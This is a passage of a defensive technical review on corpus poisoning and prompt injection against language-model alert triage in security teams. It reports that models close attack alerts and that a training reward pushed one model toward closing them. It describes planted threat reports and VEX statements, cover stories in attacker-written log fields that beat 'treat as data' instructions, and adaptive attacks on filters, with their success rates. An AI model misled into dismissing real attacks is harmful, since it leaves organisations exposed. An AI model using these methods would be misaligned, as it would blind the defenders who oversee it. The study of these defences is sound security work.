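A company might also publish a false statement in good faith. An agent could read a planted write-up, conclude that the company's product is safe and write a "not affected" statement, which the company then signs and publishes. Under CISA's minimum requirements, the statement must name a person or organisation as its author but need not name the tool that generated it. Customers might therefore never learn that a model made the judgement, and their own triage systems could retrieve the statement as the maker's official position.

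### What a false statement would do

*Hidden Dependencies and Component Variants in SBOM-Based Software Composition Analysis* (2026) explains that scanners can use VEX either to suppress a finding or to annotate it. If the VEX statement is false, an analyst can still see an annotated finding and question the reason given, but a suppressed finding disappears from the team's list while the flaw remains in the program. This can happen without a language model, so verification prompting can't help.

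DefectDojo, a program for managing vulnerabilities, records "not affected" and "fixed" entries as inactive. Entries with a status it doesn't recognise stay active, so that a future change to the format can't silently hide a real vulnerability. "Under investigation" entries also stay active, but with the severity "Info". A false or forgotten "under investigation" status could therefore push a serious flaw down the queue, even though nobody has claimed that the product is safe.

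A true statement can also hide a real vulnerability if software applies it too broadly. Suppose the invoicing program uses the same file-reading component through two libraries, one for importing invoices and one for printing them. The maker of the printing library correctly states that the library never runs the vulnerable code. A security tool should then dismiss the finding only for the printing library, but a careless tool might dismiss it for the whole program, including the import library, which reads files from strangers. CISA warns customers not to assume that a component's status also applies to a product that contains it, and advises them to check every path through which the component enters the product.

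A false statement from a trusted maker could reach every customer who imports its files automatically, but it is unclear how many do. *A Practical Solution to Systematically Monitor Inconsistencies in SBOM-based Vulnerability Scanners* (2025) found that few tools automatically process the VEX data in CycloneDX, another common format, and it found no real component list with such data embedded. This limits the damage for CycloneDX today, but the finding doesn't cover CSAF or OpenVEX.

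CISA says tools should validate the accuracy of VEX information, with human analysts where necessary. *S3C2 Summit 2024-08* (2025) describes a government meeting on software supply chains where participants complained that they saw a lot of trust and very few checks. They didn't know which issuers of VEX statements to believe. One was interested in audits of the companies that produce the statements, and several wanted more openness about statements that had proved wrong, so that customers could learn which issuers to trust.

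## How well do source checks and passage filters work?

A team can check for a planted document when it enters the corpus, when the system retrieves it and when the model answers from it. Research on defences has concentrated on the last two stages. Xu and colleagues reviewed 64 studies of attacks and 56 of defences. In 42 of the attack studies the attacker started by placing something in the corpus, but only four of the defence studies worked mainly at that point. Two of those four deal with provenance, and the other two trace a bad answer back to its source.

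### Checks before a document enters the corpus

*RAG-H* (Ceraku, 2026) describes entry checks for a SOC. The software verifies a document's digital signature if it has one, and checks that required fields, dates and indicators have the right format. It also looks for text containing instructions to a model and considers the source's reputation. It combines the results into a trust score, rejects documents with low scores, labels those in the middle as low-confidence and admits the rest normally. The score stays with the document so that later stages can use it.

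A team can also limit how much a stored document influences verdicts. Quarantine keeps new documents out of the searchable corpus until a person has reviewed them or a waiting period has ended. The team can also keep sources it trusts to different degrees in separate indexes, such as one for reviewed notes and one for public blogs, and decide how many passages each may contribute. If three of the five places in the prompt always go to the reviewed index, planted blog posts can fill at most two. Ceraku's experiments test neither measure.

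| Check at entry | What it can stop | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | A forged or altered report in a known publisher's name | A false report signed by the publisher, or by an intruder using its account |
| List of allowed sources | Reports from unknown sites | A false claim that an allowed source repeats |
| Format check | Incomplete records, malformed indicators, obvious orders to a model | A plain false statement in a well-formed report |
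| Quarantine | A false report that somebody exposes during the wait | A false report published long before the attack |
| Separate indexes | Public documents crowding out reviewed ones | A false document in the reviewed index, such as a wrongly closed ticket |

The fourth row describes a realistic attack that Jia and colleagues tested, in which the attacker publishes a blog post calling a domain harmless before using the domain. Quarantining the post for a week wouldn't expose it, because nobody would have a reason to contradict it yet. A VirusTotal look-up would probably find nothing against the unused domain, which would seem to confirm the post's claim.

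Entry checks are also of little use for logs, because the source is genuine even when an outsider chose some of the text.

### How AuthRank scores a document

An attacker can easily imitate the style of a threat report, so Jia and colleagues score each document by how much support it has from the rest of the corpus. Their method, AuthRank, adapts PageRank, which Google used to rank web pages by the links pointing to them. It has five steps, and the first four run before any question arrives.

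1. **Infer citations.** Threat reports rarely cite one another explicitly, and a report may cite another only to refute it. So a language model, Gemma 2 27B, compares pairs of documents whose cosine similarity is above 0.5. If the newer document continues the discussion in the older one, the software records a citation from newer to older, with a strength between 0 and 1.
2. **Calculate PageRank.** Each document receives a small basic score plus a share of the score of every document that cites it.
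3. **Reduce the scores of old documents.** A document keeps its full score until it reaches a chosen age, then loses one percentage point for each further month.
4. **Add author credibility.** This is the average score of the author's earlier documents. If there are several authors, the software averages over them. It adds the result to the score from step 3 and rescales the totals so that the lowest in the corpus is 0 and the highest is 1.
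5. **Re-rank the passages.** For a system that needs k passages, the software first retrieves the 2k most similar to the question. It then keeps the k with the highest AuthRank and shows the model their scores, with instructions to take them into account.

The formula for step 2 is:

α(d) = (1 − β)/n + β × Σ [w(c, d) / W(c)] × α(c)

Here α(d) is the score of document d, n is the number of documents and β is 0.85. The sum covers every document c that cites d, where w(c, d) is the strength of that citation and W(c) is the total strength of all c's citations. A document that cites many others therefore divides its support among them.

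An example corpus has four documents. A is the oldest genuine report. B is a later genuine report that cites A. C is the newest genuine report, and it cites A with strength 0.6 and B with strength 0.2. P is planted, and it neither cites the others nor is cited by them. None of the four is old enough to lose points in step 3. A and C have the same author, and the other authors have no earlier work in the corpus.

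| Document | PageRank | Author credibility | Total | AuthRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, oldest genuine report | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.63 |
| B, later genuine report | 0.045 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.08 |
| C, newest genuine report | 0.038 | 0.100 | 0.138 | 1.00 |
| P, planted report | 0.038 | 0 | 0.038 | 0 |

C and P have the same PageRank because no document has cited either of them yet. The reduction for age does little to help C, because A would have to be more than five years past the chosen age before its PageRank fell to C's level. Only author credibility separates C, the new genuine report, from P, the planted one, and only if the reports name their real authors. A planted report that falsely named A's author would score as well as C, so the method needs the signature check at entry.

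### What the AuthRank tests found

Jia and colleagues first tested AuthRank on MS MARCO, a public set of web-search questions, with one to five planted documents per question. AuthRank improved accuracy by about 10 to 15 percent in most cases. MS MARCO doesn't include authors or dates, so this improvement comes from the inferred citations alone.

They then built a corpus of about 300 excerpts on threat groups and asked five questions, each with ten planted passages. The system answered four correctly. In those four, the best genuine source scored between 0.85 and 0.94, and the best planted passage between 0.25 and 0.33. For the fifth question, the system retrieved only planted passages, none scoring above 0.22, and the model declined to answer, which was right given the evidence it had. Re-ranking could not recover a genuine source because it can only choose among the passages that the similarity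 search has already found.

In the test with the blog post about the unused domain, the unprotected system labeled the domain harmless based on that one document. With AuthRank, the post scored 0.05, a less similar genuine document ranked first, and the model answered that it didn't know.

These demonstrations are encouraging, but there are only six. The five questions were about well-known groups with years of coverage, which is the best case for a method that relies on support from other documents. Jia and colleagues also assume that the attacker doesn't know about the scoring. They say they have yet to study attacks that use false author names or artificially inflated authority.

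### Several filters together in RAG-H

Ceraku's RAG-H combines the entry checks with a support graph much like AuthRank's, and takes its two-pass retrieval from earlier work by Jia and colleagues. It adds feedback from analysts, who raise a source's reputation by confirming its documents and lower it by rejecting them. Before the model reads a passage, fixed rules delete lines that look like instructions. This may stop some prompt injection but not false statements.

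Ceraku tested the system with GPT-4o-mini, 100 automatically generated questions and five retrieved passages per question. On the poisoned corpus, the median poison inclusion rate fell from about 0.6 to about 0.4, or from three planted passages in five to two in five. That reduction may not be enough, because Zou and colleagues found that attacks that put two planted passages among the five in the prompt succeeded almost as often as attacks with three.

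The corpus was heavily poisoned, though the paper is inconsistent about how heavily. The abstract and conclusion give 300 documents, 90 of them planted (30 percent), but the description of the set-up gives 200 to 500 documents, of which 90 would be between 18 and 45 percent. A real team might face much lower levels, and it is hard to judge from these results how the filters would perform there.

Measured accuracy was lower with the defences than without them, on both the clean and the poisoned corpus. Ceraku explains that the protected system often refused to answer or passed the question to an analyst, and the test counted every refusal as an error. For triage, a refusal is much better than a false "harmless" verdict, but the accuracy score treats them the same, so it can't show how many dangerous mistakes the filters prevented. The paper proposes a measure for this, the Poison Impact Rate,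 and concludes that layered controls reduce it, but doesn't report its value. The analysts' feedback was also simulated.

### Filters that look for similar passages

A filter can also compare the retrieved passages with one another. Texts that an attacker generates for the same question tend to resemble each other. *GuardRAG* (2026) examined 900 cases across three attacks and three question sets. In 896 of them, the planted documents were more similar to each other than to the genuine ones.

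*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses this pattern in the first of two stages. It sorts the passages' vectors into two clusters and removes a cluster that looks suspiciously uniform. It also measures how many words the passages in a cluster share, to avoid discarding genuine passages grouped with one planted text. In the second stage, the model writes out information about the question from its training, compares this with the remaining passages, discards those that conflict and answers from whichever source seems more reliable.

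The first stage can do little against a single planted document, because there are no other planted documents for it to resemble. The table shows how often the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded with one planted text per question against Mistral Nemo, a mid-sized open model.

| Question set | No defence | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 68% | 54% | 13% |
| Natural Questions | 51% | 40% | 11% |
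| MS MARCO | 43% | 44% | 12% |

Most of the protection comes from the second stage, which depends on what the model learned in training. That works for general-knowledge questions, which make up all three sets, but not for questions about a newly registered domain.

Genuine threat reports can also form tight clusters, since several security firms may describe the same incident using the same indicators. A filter that removes such clusters could discard reports that corroborate one another.

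### Answering from each passage separately

In ordinary RAG, one persuasive passage can change how the model interprets the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which prevents this by having the model answer separately from each passage or small group of passages. A planted passage can then corrupt only the answer from its own group.

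The software still has to combine the answers, which may use different words for the same thing. One version extracts keywords, counts each at most once per answer, and keeps those that appear in enough answers. The model then writes a final response from these keywords, without access to the passages. A second version combines the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next word. Because a probability can't exceed 1, each passage has limited influence.

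RobustRAG can offer a mathematical guarantee for some questions. Suppose the attacker may add up to k′ passages to the retrieved set, with any content and in any position. Let a be the correct answer, r′ any response that the system could then give, and M a score of 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. The guarantee is:

M(r′, a) ≥ τ for every possible r′

If τ is 1, no attack within that limit can make the answer wrong, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. On RealtimeQA, one of the question sets, RobustRAG answered 71 percent of questions correctly without an attack and could guarantee a correct answer for 38 percent. Plain RAG answered 69 percent correctly but could not guarantee any. In tests with real attacks, RobustRAG cut the attacks' success rate from over 90 percent to about 10 percent.

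A SOC can calculate the guarantee for a set of test questions but not for a live alert, because the calculation requires the correct answer. The guarantee also requires useful genuine passages to outnumber planted ones. The main experiments allow one planted passage among ten, which Xiang and colleagues consider realistic for web search because an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top results. For a new domain, however, an attacker may well control most of the results.

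A simple vote on whether cedar-ledger.example is dangerous shows the effect. Each passage about the domain gets one vote, and passages that don't address the question abstain.

| Situation | Votes for "malicious" | Votes for "harmless" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known domain, three genuine passages describe the attack | 3 | 2 | Malicious |
| Known domain, genuine passages give only registration and hosting | 0 | 2 | Harmless |
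| New domain, one genuine passage describes the attack | 1 | 2 | Harmless |

In the second row, two planted passages outvote three genuine ones because none of the genuine ones answers the question. Saved tickets that repeat the false claim make this worse because each copy counts as an independent vote. Requiring at least three votes for any verdict would leave the last two situations undecided, which is safer, but the attacker could then plant a third report.

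Answering from each document separately also loses information. An alert may look dangerous only when a document about a program is read together with one about a domain. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, again with Mistral Nemo and no attack, plain RAG correctly answered 78 percent of questions on HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts, while RobustRAG correctly answered 54 percent. On Natural Questions, the figures were 69 and 57 percent.

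Another approach is to monitor the model rather than filter the passages. In *RevPRAG*, Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024) trained a detector on activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a prompt. The detector recognised about 98 percent of poisoned answers and raised false alarms on roughly 1 percent of correct ones. It needs access to the model's internals, which teams using a commercial model through the vendor's service normally don't have.

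### Do the filters survive an attacker who knows about them?

Filters often rely on planted text looking unusual, but Xu and colleagues warn that newer attacks use fluent text that fits the corpus. In its review of earlier work, *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports that a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict, had limited success on technical documents. The review also cites a benchmark of 13 attacks and 7 defences in which combined defences did better than single ones but still left some risk.

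*TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) combines three checks. The first converts the retrieved passages into vectors with a second embedding model, groups them into clusters and keeps the largest cluster. The second looks for passages whose opening closely matches the question, a common feature of text written to rank highly. The third, which is optional, uses a language model to check whether each passage contradicts what it learned in training. The table compares the first two checks with other defences, using 100 questions from each question set, five planted texts per question and 50 retrieved passages. The first number in each cell is the percentage of attacks that succeeded, and the second is the percentage of correct answers under attack.

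| Defence | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 / 33 | 87 / 13 | 64 / 32 |
| TrustRAG, without its model check | 2 / 74 | 11 / 57 | 20 / 60 |
| RobustRAG, majority vote | 2 / 63 | 1 / 5 | 5 / 76 |
| TRIS, first two checks | 3 / 74 | 14 / 58 | 4 / 76 |

RobustRAG let only 1 percent of attacks succeed on HotpotQA, but it also answered only 5 percent of the questions correctly, so attack success alone isn't enough to judge a defense. With a better setting, in a smaller test of 30 questions, it answered 67 percent correctly and let 3 percent of attacks succeed. Bin Munir and colleagues therefore don't claim that TRIS is better than a well-tuned rival. They also describe TrustRAG as using a learned trust score, whereas Zhou and colleagues describe it as a clustering method that needs no training, and their version of RobustRAG is simplified. The results may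 therefore not reflect how either system performs as designed.

The most useful test of TRIS used an attacker who knew it was in place and reworded the planted texts, which made the second check almost useless. With only the first two checks running, attack success on Natural Questions rose from 3 to 32 percent. Adding the third check lowered it to 15 percent but took another 16 to 19 seconds per question. In a separate test on 30 questions, attackers who adapted succeeded 27 to 33 percent of the time against TRIS with all three checks and 20 to 30 percent of the time against TrustRAG with its model check. The two were about equally vulnerable, since those differences amount to one or two questions.

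Bin Munir and colleagues did not test an attacker who also knows which second embedding model the filter uses, or one who knows every setting. Xu and colleagues found that few defences have been tested against attackers who know about them, and name RobustRAG as one of the exceptions. A low attack success rate in a test without such attackers is therefore best read as a result against attackers who don't know about the defence.

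TRIS needs enough passages to sort. When the system retrieved only five, attacks succeeded for 85 to 93 percent of the questions, and the results became stable only at ten or more. A system that reads five passages should therefore retrieve more than five before filtering. When the attacker planted only one text per question, the tested attack failed even without a defence, so the test doesn't show whether TRIS would stop a one-document attack such as CorruptRAG, which succeeded against unprotected systems.

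A filter can also cause the error it is meant to prevent. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) compared answers to the same questions with a clean and a poisoned corpus, each with and without a defence. They found that defences stopped some attacks but also introduced the attacker's chosen answer in cases where it hadn't appeared without the defence. The defences ranked differently depending on how success was measured. In triage, a filter could similarly delete the only genuine warning about a domain, so the system closes an alert it would otherwise have escalated.

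### Fresh intelligence or trusted intelligence

A new threat has few trusted sources, so a strict filter can remove the earliest warnings along with the planted documents. *CamoDocs* (2026) measured this effect by running TrustRAG on questions about fictional events. The model had to rely on the retrieved documents because it couldn't have learned the answers in training. Even with no attack, TrustRAG removed 91 percent of those documents, and the share of correct answers fell from 29 to 6 percent. A model is in much the same position when it is asked about a newly registered domain.

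Other checks can also count against accurate reports. AuthRank gives a low score to a genuine discovery by an author who is new to the corpus. Jia and colleagues call this a real drawback because first reports matter most in threat intelligence, but they didn't measure how often it would happen. Janku and colleagues' tool also wrongly flagged accurate reports about new threats.

Suppose a team imports 42 reports in a month from authors it doesn't know. Forty are genuine first reports, two are planted, and all of them score below the filter's threshold. If the filter deletes everything below the threshold, the team loses 40 real warnings in order to stop two planted reports, but switching it off lets the planted reports in with the rest.

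This objection is strong against deleting documents but weaker against labelling them. Ceraku's system admits documents in the middle range with a low-confidence label, and TRIS's third check keeps any passage that it can't judge. On ten questions about events after the model's training, the third check wrongly removed none of 50 genuine documents, while the first two removed all 30 planted ones. However, the planted documents don't appear to have been reworded to evade the filter. If they had been, the second check would have helped little and the third would have had no knowledge to draw on, leaving only the clustering to catch them. Ranking a passage low can also have the same effect as deleting it, because only the top k passages reach the model.

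A team can avoid part of the trade-off by requiring more evidence for reassurances than for warnings. An unsupported report that a domain is dangerous could be enough to send an alert to an analyst, but the team would ignore a report that a domain is safe until a source that the attacker can't write to confirms it. If the 40 genuine reports in the example are warnings and the two planted ones are reassurances, the team keeps all 40 and ignores both planted ones.

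None of the systems described here applies this rule, so its effect is unmeasured. The software would have to recognise whether a document suggests that a domain is safe or dangerous, which is difficult when a one-sided report implies that the domain is safe without saying so. Attackers could plant false warnings to waste analysts' time, and the rule would also delay genuine corrections. But in both cases the alert stays open, so an analyst can still examine it.

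## What should the system be allowed to close without an analyst?

Source checks and filters let some planted documents through, so a team also has to limit what a wrong verdict can lead the system to do. Closing an alert without review saves an analyst's time, but if the alert was real, the team misses an attack.

### When closing an alert pays

Let p be the probability that an alert comes from an attack, R the cost of reviewing it and M the cost of missing an attack. Closing the alert has an expected cost of pM, while sending it to an analyst costs R. Closing therefore pays only if

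p < R / M

Suppose a review costs $30 and a missed attack costs $300,000 on average. The threshold is 30/300,000 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000. If a model puts the probability that an alert is harmless at 99 percent, p is 0.01, which is 100 times the threshold.

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, derive almost the same threshold by dividing the cost of a false alarm by the sum of the costs of a false alarm and a miss, which gives 0.00009999 with these figures. They also point out that the model's probabilities must be calibrated, so that, for example, about 10 percent of the alerts it gives a 10 percent chance of being attacks really are attacks. They tested their method only by simulating decisions on recorded network traffic, without analysts. Their rule to escalate alerts with a probability between 0.45 and 0.55 made no difference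 with the costs they chose, because the software already escalated every alert above their threshold of 0.09.

The threshold also limits the share of attacks the software may close. Suppose one alert in 1,000 comes from an attack and the software closes 90 percent of the false alarms. If it also closes a share m of the attacks, attacks make up about m × 0.001 / 0.9 of the closed alerts. This fraction stays below 0.0001 only if m is below about 9 percent.

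Showing that a system meets this standard takes a lot of evidence. To be 95 percent sure that fewer than one closed alert in 10,000 is an attack, a team would have to check about 30,000 randomly chosen closed alerts and find no attacks. Even then, the result would apply to ordinary traffic, not to an attacker who has prepared a document for one particular alert.

### How many attacks a triage model removes

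*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) measures how many attacks are missed when a language model triages alerts. The simulated company has 200 people, logs about 415,000 events a day and is modelled on Google's public descriptions of its infrastructure. Conventional software combines suspicious events into alerts and gives each alert a risk score. The model then reads the alert, up to 25 of the events behind it, and background such as a person's role and usual working hours. It answers "malicious", "benign" or "needs review" and states its confidence. The software closes the alert if the model answers "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.7.

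One attack can cause several alerts, so Canale counts a detected attack as lost only when none of its alerts is left. The conventional software detected 39 of the 73 attacks in the first test. The table shows the results after two Google models, the small Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and the larger Gemini 4, triaged the alerts.

| Triage | False-positive alerts per day | Detected attacks left with no alert |
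|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 0 of 39 |
| Flash-lite | 2.7 | 17 of 39 |
| Flash-lite with stricter limits | 7.3 | 11 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 of 39 |

Both models removed about 90 percent of the false positives, but they also removed 31 to 44 percent of the detected attacks, far more than the 9 percent in the example above. The stricter limits allowed the model to close an alert only if its confidence was at least 0.9 and the risk score was below 0.9. These limits kept six attacks from being removed but added 4.6 false positives a day.

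Most of these losses were ordinary mistakes. Hostile text appeared in only a tenth of the fields an attacker could write to, and in a separate test such text hardly affected the verdicts. Neither model cited an event missing from the evidence, so a check for invented citations would not have caught the mistakes.

Training can push a model further towards closing alerts. Canale trained a small open model with a reward of +1 for closing a false positive, −1 for closing an attack, +0.5 for sending an attack to review and 0 for sending a false positive to review. If p is the probability that an alert is an attack, the expected reward is 1 − 2p for closing it and 0.5p for sending it to review, so closing earns more whenever p is below 0.4. This threshold is 4,000 times the one in the dollar example. The model closed 36 percent of alerts about attack types it had not seen before at the start, and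 between 43 and 86 percent after each of the six training runs. Canale suspects that the reward caused the increase but could not prove it, because making the penalty for closing an attack five times as large helped in one run and not in another.

### Cover stories and instructions

Canale also tested hostile text in the parts of a log that an attacker controls, such as a program's name or the reason given for using emergency access. Fixed instructions to the model rarely worked. They made flash-lite close one attack it would otherwise have kept open, but did not make Gemini 4 close any.

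In a harder test, another model played the attacker. It wrote a hostile text, saw the triage model's verdict and tried again if the attack was still open. The percentages in the table exclude attacks that the triage model closed even without hostile text.

| | Flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks tested | 46 | 28 |
| Closed without hostile text | 19 | 4 |
| Others closed after one attempt | 22% | 17% |
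| Others closed within four attempts | 37% | 17% |
| Others closed within eight attempts | 56% | Not tested |
| The same, with the stricter limits | 30% within eight | 8% within four |

The successful texts were cover stories that presented the attacker's activity as routine or approved work. The prompt told the model to treat every field as untrusted data and never as an instruction, but a cover story contains no instructions for the model to disregard. Similarly, in Pandey and Bhujang's log experiment, false claims of authority succeeded where direct orders failed.

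A real intruder may not be able to see the system's verdicts, so the figures for one attempt are probably more realistic. Retrying is also risky, because the model classified the activity as malicious in more than 80 percent of the attempts.

### Fixed rules that decide before the model

Canale then built a complete system in which fixed rules first decide which alerts the model may close. Alerts about rare and severe events go straight to analysts, as does every alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more. The model can close the others only if its confidence is at least 0.9. The system also improves detection by linking people, devices and services, so that suspicious activity by one raises the risk scores of the others.

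In three simulations with 209 attacks, this system detected 127. Of those, 102 would have reached analysts regardless of the model's verdict, and the other 25 depended on it. Gemini 4 dismissed none of those 25 and cut false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. The simulated attacker wrote cover stories for seven of the attacks but failed to hide any of them. But in three new simulations, the model dismissed four attacks. Canale concludes that the perfect result was specific to the first three simulations.

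The fixed rules limiting what the model could close explain only part of the result. They accounted for only four of the attacks kept across the first three simulations. Gemini 4 still closed 109 alerts that showed attack events, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. The detection stage also mattered. On one simulation, the same model kept 37 percent of all attacks with a simpler detection stage and 67 percent with a better one.

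A limit based on the model's stated confidence is especially weak. Canale's trained models gave a confidence of 0.9 with every answer, so the limit never stopped them, and one of them missed 15 of the 25 attacks. A limit based on a risk score that software calculates before the model reads anything doesn't have this problem.

This is the most direct evidence on how much authority a triage model should have, but it comes from one author and one simulator. The simulated company suffers about 49 attacks a day, far more than a real company of 200 people would. The sample of 25 attacks is also too small for a precise estimate, because a model that missed 11 percent of such attacks would still miss none of 25 in about one test in twenty. On attack types that Canale had not used to tune the detection rules, the system detected only 14 of 81, and limiting the model's authority does not help catch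 attacks that never raise an alert.

The hostile text was also in the alerts rather than in a corpus. The study therefore tests whether a cover story can mislead a model (the generation condition), but not whether a system would retrieve one. A planted report with the same story might be more persuasive because it looks like a separate source.

### A rule for text that outsiders can write

The previous section suggested requiring more evidence for reassurances than for warnings. The success of cover stories supports a stricter rule: text that an outsider can write may raise an alert's priority but never lower it. The reason lies in how evidence changes a probability. In terms of odds, the probability of an attack divided by the probability of no attack:

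odds after reading = odds before × P(text | attack) / P(text | no attack)

The last fraction compares how often such a text accompanies attacks with how often it accompanies harmless activity. Suppose an alert has a one in 1,000 chance of being an attack. To lower that to one in 10,000, a reassuring text would have to be about ten times as common with harmless activity as with attacks. If attackers can write the same text whenever they like, it may become equally common with both. The fraction is then 1, and the text should not change the verdict. A warning can still change the verdict, because an intruder has little reason to describe their own server as malicious.

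Software can enforce the rule by judging each alert twice. Let V be the evidence that outsiders can't write, U the text that they can, and f the priority that the system assigns:

priority = the higher of f(V) and f(V, U)

The priority can't fall below f(V), whatever an attacker writes in U. In the cedar-ledger.example case, V includes the laptop's record of which program sent the files and the company's list of suppliers. If neither explains the connection, the alert stays open, however many planted reports describe a billing service. If the domain is on the supplier list, the system may close the alert.

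The rule works only under three conditions:

- The system must retrieve V separately, so that planted passages can't displace it.
- An alert must stay open unless V contains a reason to close it. In an SQL injection attack, the attacker writes the web address that contains the evidence, so the address belongs to U. A judgement based on V alone might find nothing suspicious and close the alert.
- A saved ticket must count as U if the verdict in it relied on U.

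Like this rule, Canale's fixed rules prevent a cover story from reversing their decision to send an alert to an analyst. But outsiders' text can still influence the verdict on the remaining alerts. No published experiment tests the full rule proposed here, and it doesn't protect against an intruder who can edit the supplier list. The table applies the rule to the decisions that can hide an attack.

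| Decision | If trusted evidence supports it | If only outsiders' text supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Raise an alert's priority | Automatic | Automatic, up to a limit per source |
| Close an alert | Automatic, for types of alert with a low measured miss rate | An analyst decides |
| Lower a vulnerability's priority | Automatic, if the evidence covers the exact version and configuration | Keep the original priority |
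| Exclude something from future alerts | An analyst approves it for a limited time | Refuse |

Exclusions need the strictest treatment because one wrong decision hides every later alert of the same kind.

### More reviews and false alarms

The rule sends more harmless alerts to analysts. Suppose the software closes 900 of the 1,000 alerts that arrive each day, and 300 of those closures rely on public reports or text in logs. Reviewing those 300 at $30 each would cost $9,000 a day. If a missed attack costs $300,000, the reviews pay for themselves only if they catch at least one attack every 33 days that the software would have missed. Many teams would expect fewer attacks than that and could not staff the reviews.

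In Canale's simulations, the limits on the model in the complete system kept four attacks from being missed and added only about 11 false positives, or roughly three extra reviews per attack. But at the same rate of 2.5 extra false positives a day, a company that suffers one attack a month would do about 75 extra reviews a month, and in most months the limits might not catch any additional attacks.

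A team can reduce reviews by giving the system more evidence that outsiders can't write. Approved maintenance work, the purpose of each machine and records of planned changes explain many harmless alerts. If the system can look these up, fewer of its closures depend on a public report.

Planted false warnings could also raise the priority of so many harmless alerts that analysts don't reach the real one, even though its own priority hasn't fallen. Canale measured a similar effect by multiplying the simulated company's people and traffic by ten. With a limit of ten false positives a day, one detection system went from finding 62 percent of attacks to finding 32 percent. The extra noise came from ordinary activity, and a deliberate flood of false warnings could be worse.

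A team can limit the damage from a flood of false alerts by capping how many alerts one source can raise and by reserving part of each day for alerts ranked only on trusted evidence. A flood is also much easier to notice than a wrongly closed alert. Analysts who keep finding false warnings from the same source can block it, but they have nothing to review when a planted document causes the system to close an alert.

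### RAG-H's approval gate

Ceraku's RAG-H, whose source scoring is covered in the previous section, also limits when the model's answer can lead to automatic action. The software combines the results of its earlier checks into a trust score T between 0 and 1, and sets a flag Δ to 1 if it has found contradictory evidence. It can act automatically only if T is at least a chosen threshold τ and Δ is 0. Otherwise it sends an analyst the case, the proposed action, the score, any contradictions and the supporting evidence.

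The gate's requirements also depend on the kind of output. The system automatically logs information such as a threat summary. Recommendations need an analyst's approval. Critical actions, such as blocking an address or isolating a machine, need both approval and a minimum amount of evidence.

Closing an alert isn't on this list of critical actions. If the software treats "this domain is harmless" as mere information, it could log that answer without asking anyone, even though no other output is more useful to an attacker. The remedy is to class closing, downgrading and excluding as critical actions too.

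The score could also lead the gate to a wrong decision. If two planted reports agree and no genuine report addresses the question, nothing sets the contradiction flag. In Ceraku's tests, the gate sent a substantial share of questions to analysts, especially with the poisoned corpus.

### A second agent that challenges the verdict

In some systems, another agent challenges a verdict before it takes effect. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) began by examining how ordinary agents go wrong. The researchers gave GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, 1,247 alerts from recorded network activity, 225 of them related to attacks, and let it search a working SIEM for evidence. The model dismissed between 40 and 70 percent of the attack alerts, depending on which of five common ways of organising its reasoning they used.

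The agents often took an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless. One type dismissed 98.6 percent of the attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3 percent when at least one search returned something. This supports keeping an alert open unless there is positive evidence that it is harmless. Asking the model to review its own work made its verdicts less accurate. One self-reviewing agent corrected 16 wrong verdicts but changed 79 correct ones to wrong, and another corrected 25 but changed 132 to wrong.

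Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, which divides the work among several agents. An investigator gathers evidence and reaches a verdict. A challenger sees the evidence and the verdict, but not the investigator's reasoning, and looks for contradictions or gaps. A judge then decides or asks for more evidence. It must have stronger grounds to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. AIDA missed 3.1 percent of the attack alerts and sent 18.4 percent of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5 to 14 percent for the ordinary agents.

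A miss rate of 3.1 percent would meet the 9 percent limit in the earlier example, but the challenger probably wasn't the reason. The judge overruled the investigator 31 times, always to correct a false alarm, so it never caught an attack that the investigator had dismissed. In a smaller test, the investigator alone found 92.6 percent of attacks, the same share as the full system, and removing only the challenger made no statistically significant difference.

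The evaluation of AIDA also didn't include poisoned evidence. All of AIDA's agents work from the same retrieved records, so a planted report would reach the investigator, the challenger and the judge. In a second set of recorded activity, AIDA missed one attack because its search returned only the original alert, and all three agents agreed based on that incomplete evidence. A challenger would be more useful against poisoning if it ran its own searches in sources that the investigator hadn't used. The attacks also lacked variety, since 220 of the 225 alerts came from two kinds of website scanning.

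### Do analysts catch a wrong "benign" verdict?

All these designs send doubtful cases to people, but people can defer to the software. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested this for Microsoft with 167 professional security analysts. Each analyst sorted 25 reported emails into malicious and harmless. One group saw the verdicts and explanations of Microsoft's agent, and another worked without it. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono added some by reversing verdicts and attaching plausible explanations.

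| The agent's verdict | Analysts who saw it and answered wrongly | Analysts without the agent who answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong "benign" | 46% | 17% |
| Wrong "malicious" | 54% | 48% |

The analysts deferred most to wrong "benign" verdicts, the kind of mistake that hides an attack. Those who saw one were far more likely to miss a malicious email. The difference for wrong "malicious" verdicts was small enough to be chance.

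Some of that deference was reasonable. Bono had told the analysts that 95 percent of the agent's "benign" verdicts were correct, and the verdicts helped them recognise 86 percent of harmless emails, compared with 65 percent without the agent. Each analyst saw only one wrong "benign" verdict, so the 46 percent comes from 56 decisions.

Bono concludes that analysts add little by checking emails the agent labels harmless, and that the product is right to close them without review. That doesn't follow for an attack designed to produce a wrong verdict. Of 100 malicious emails that the agent wrongly labels benign, analysts who see its verdict would catch about 54, and automatic closing would catch none. Analysts' deference to the agent makes their review less valuable, but raises the threshold for closing only modestly. With a 54 percent catch rate, closing costs less than review when p is below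 R / (0.54M), or about 0.00019 in the dollar example.

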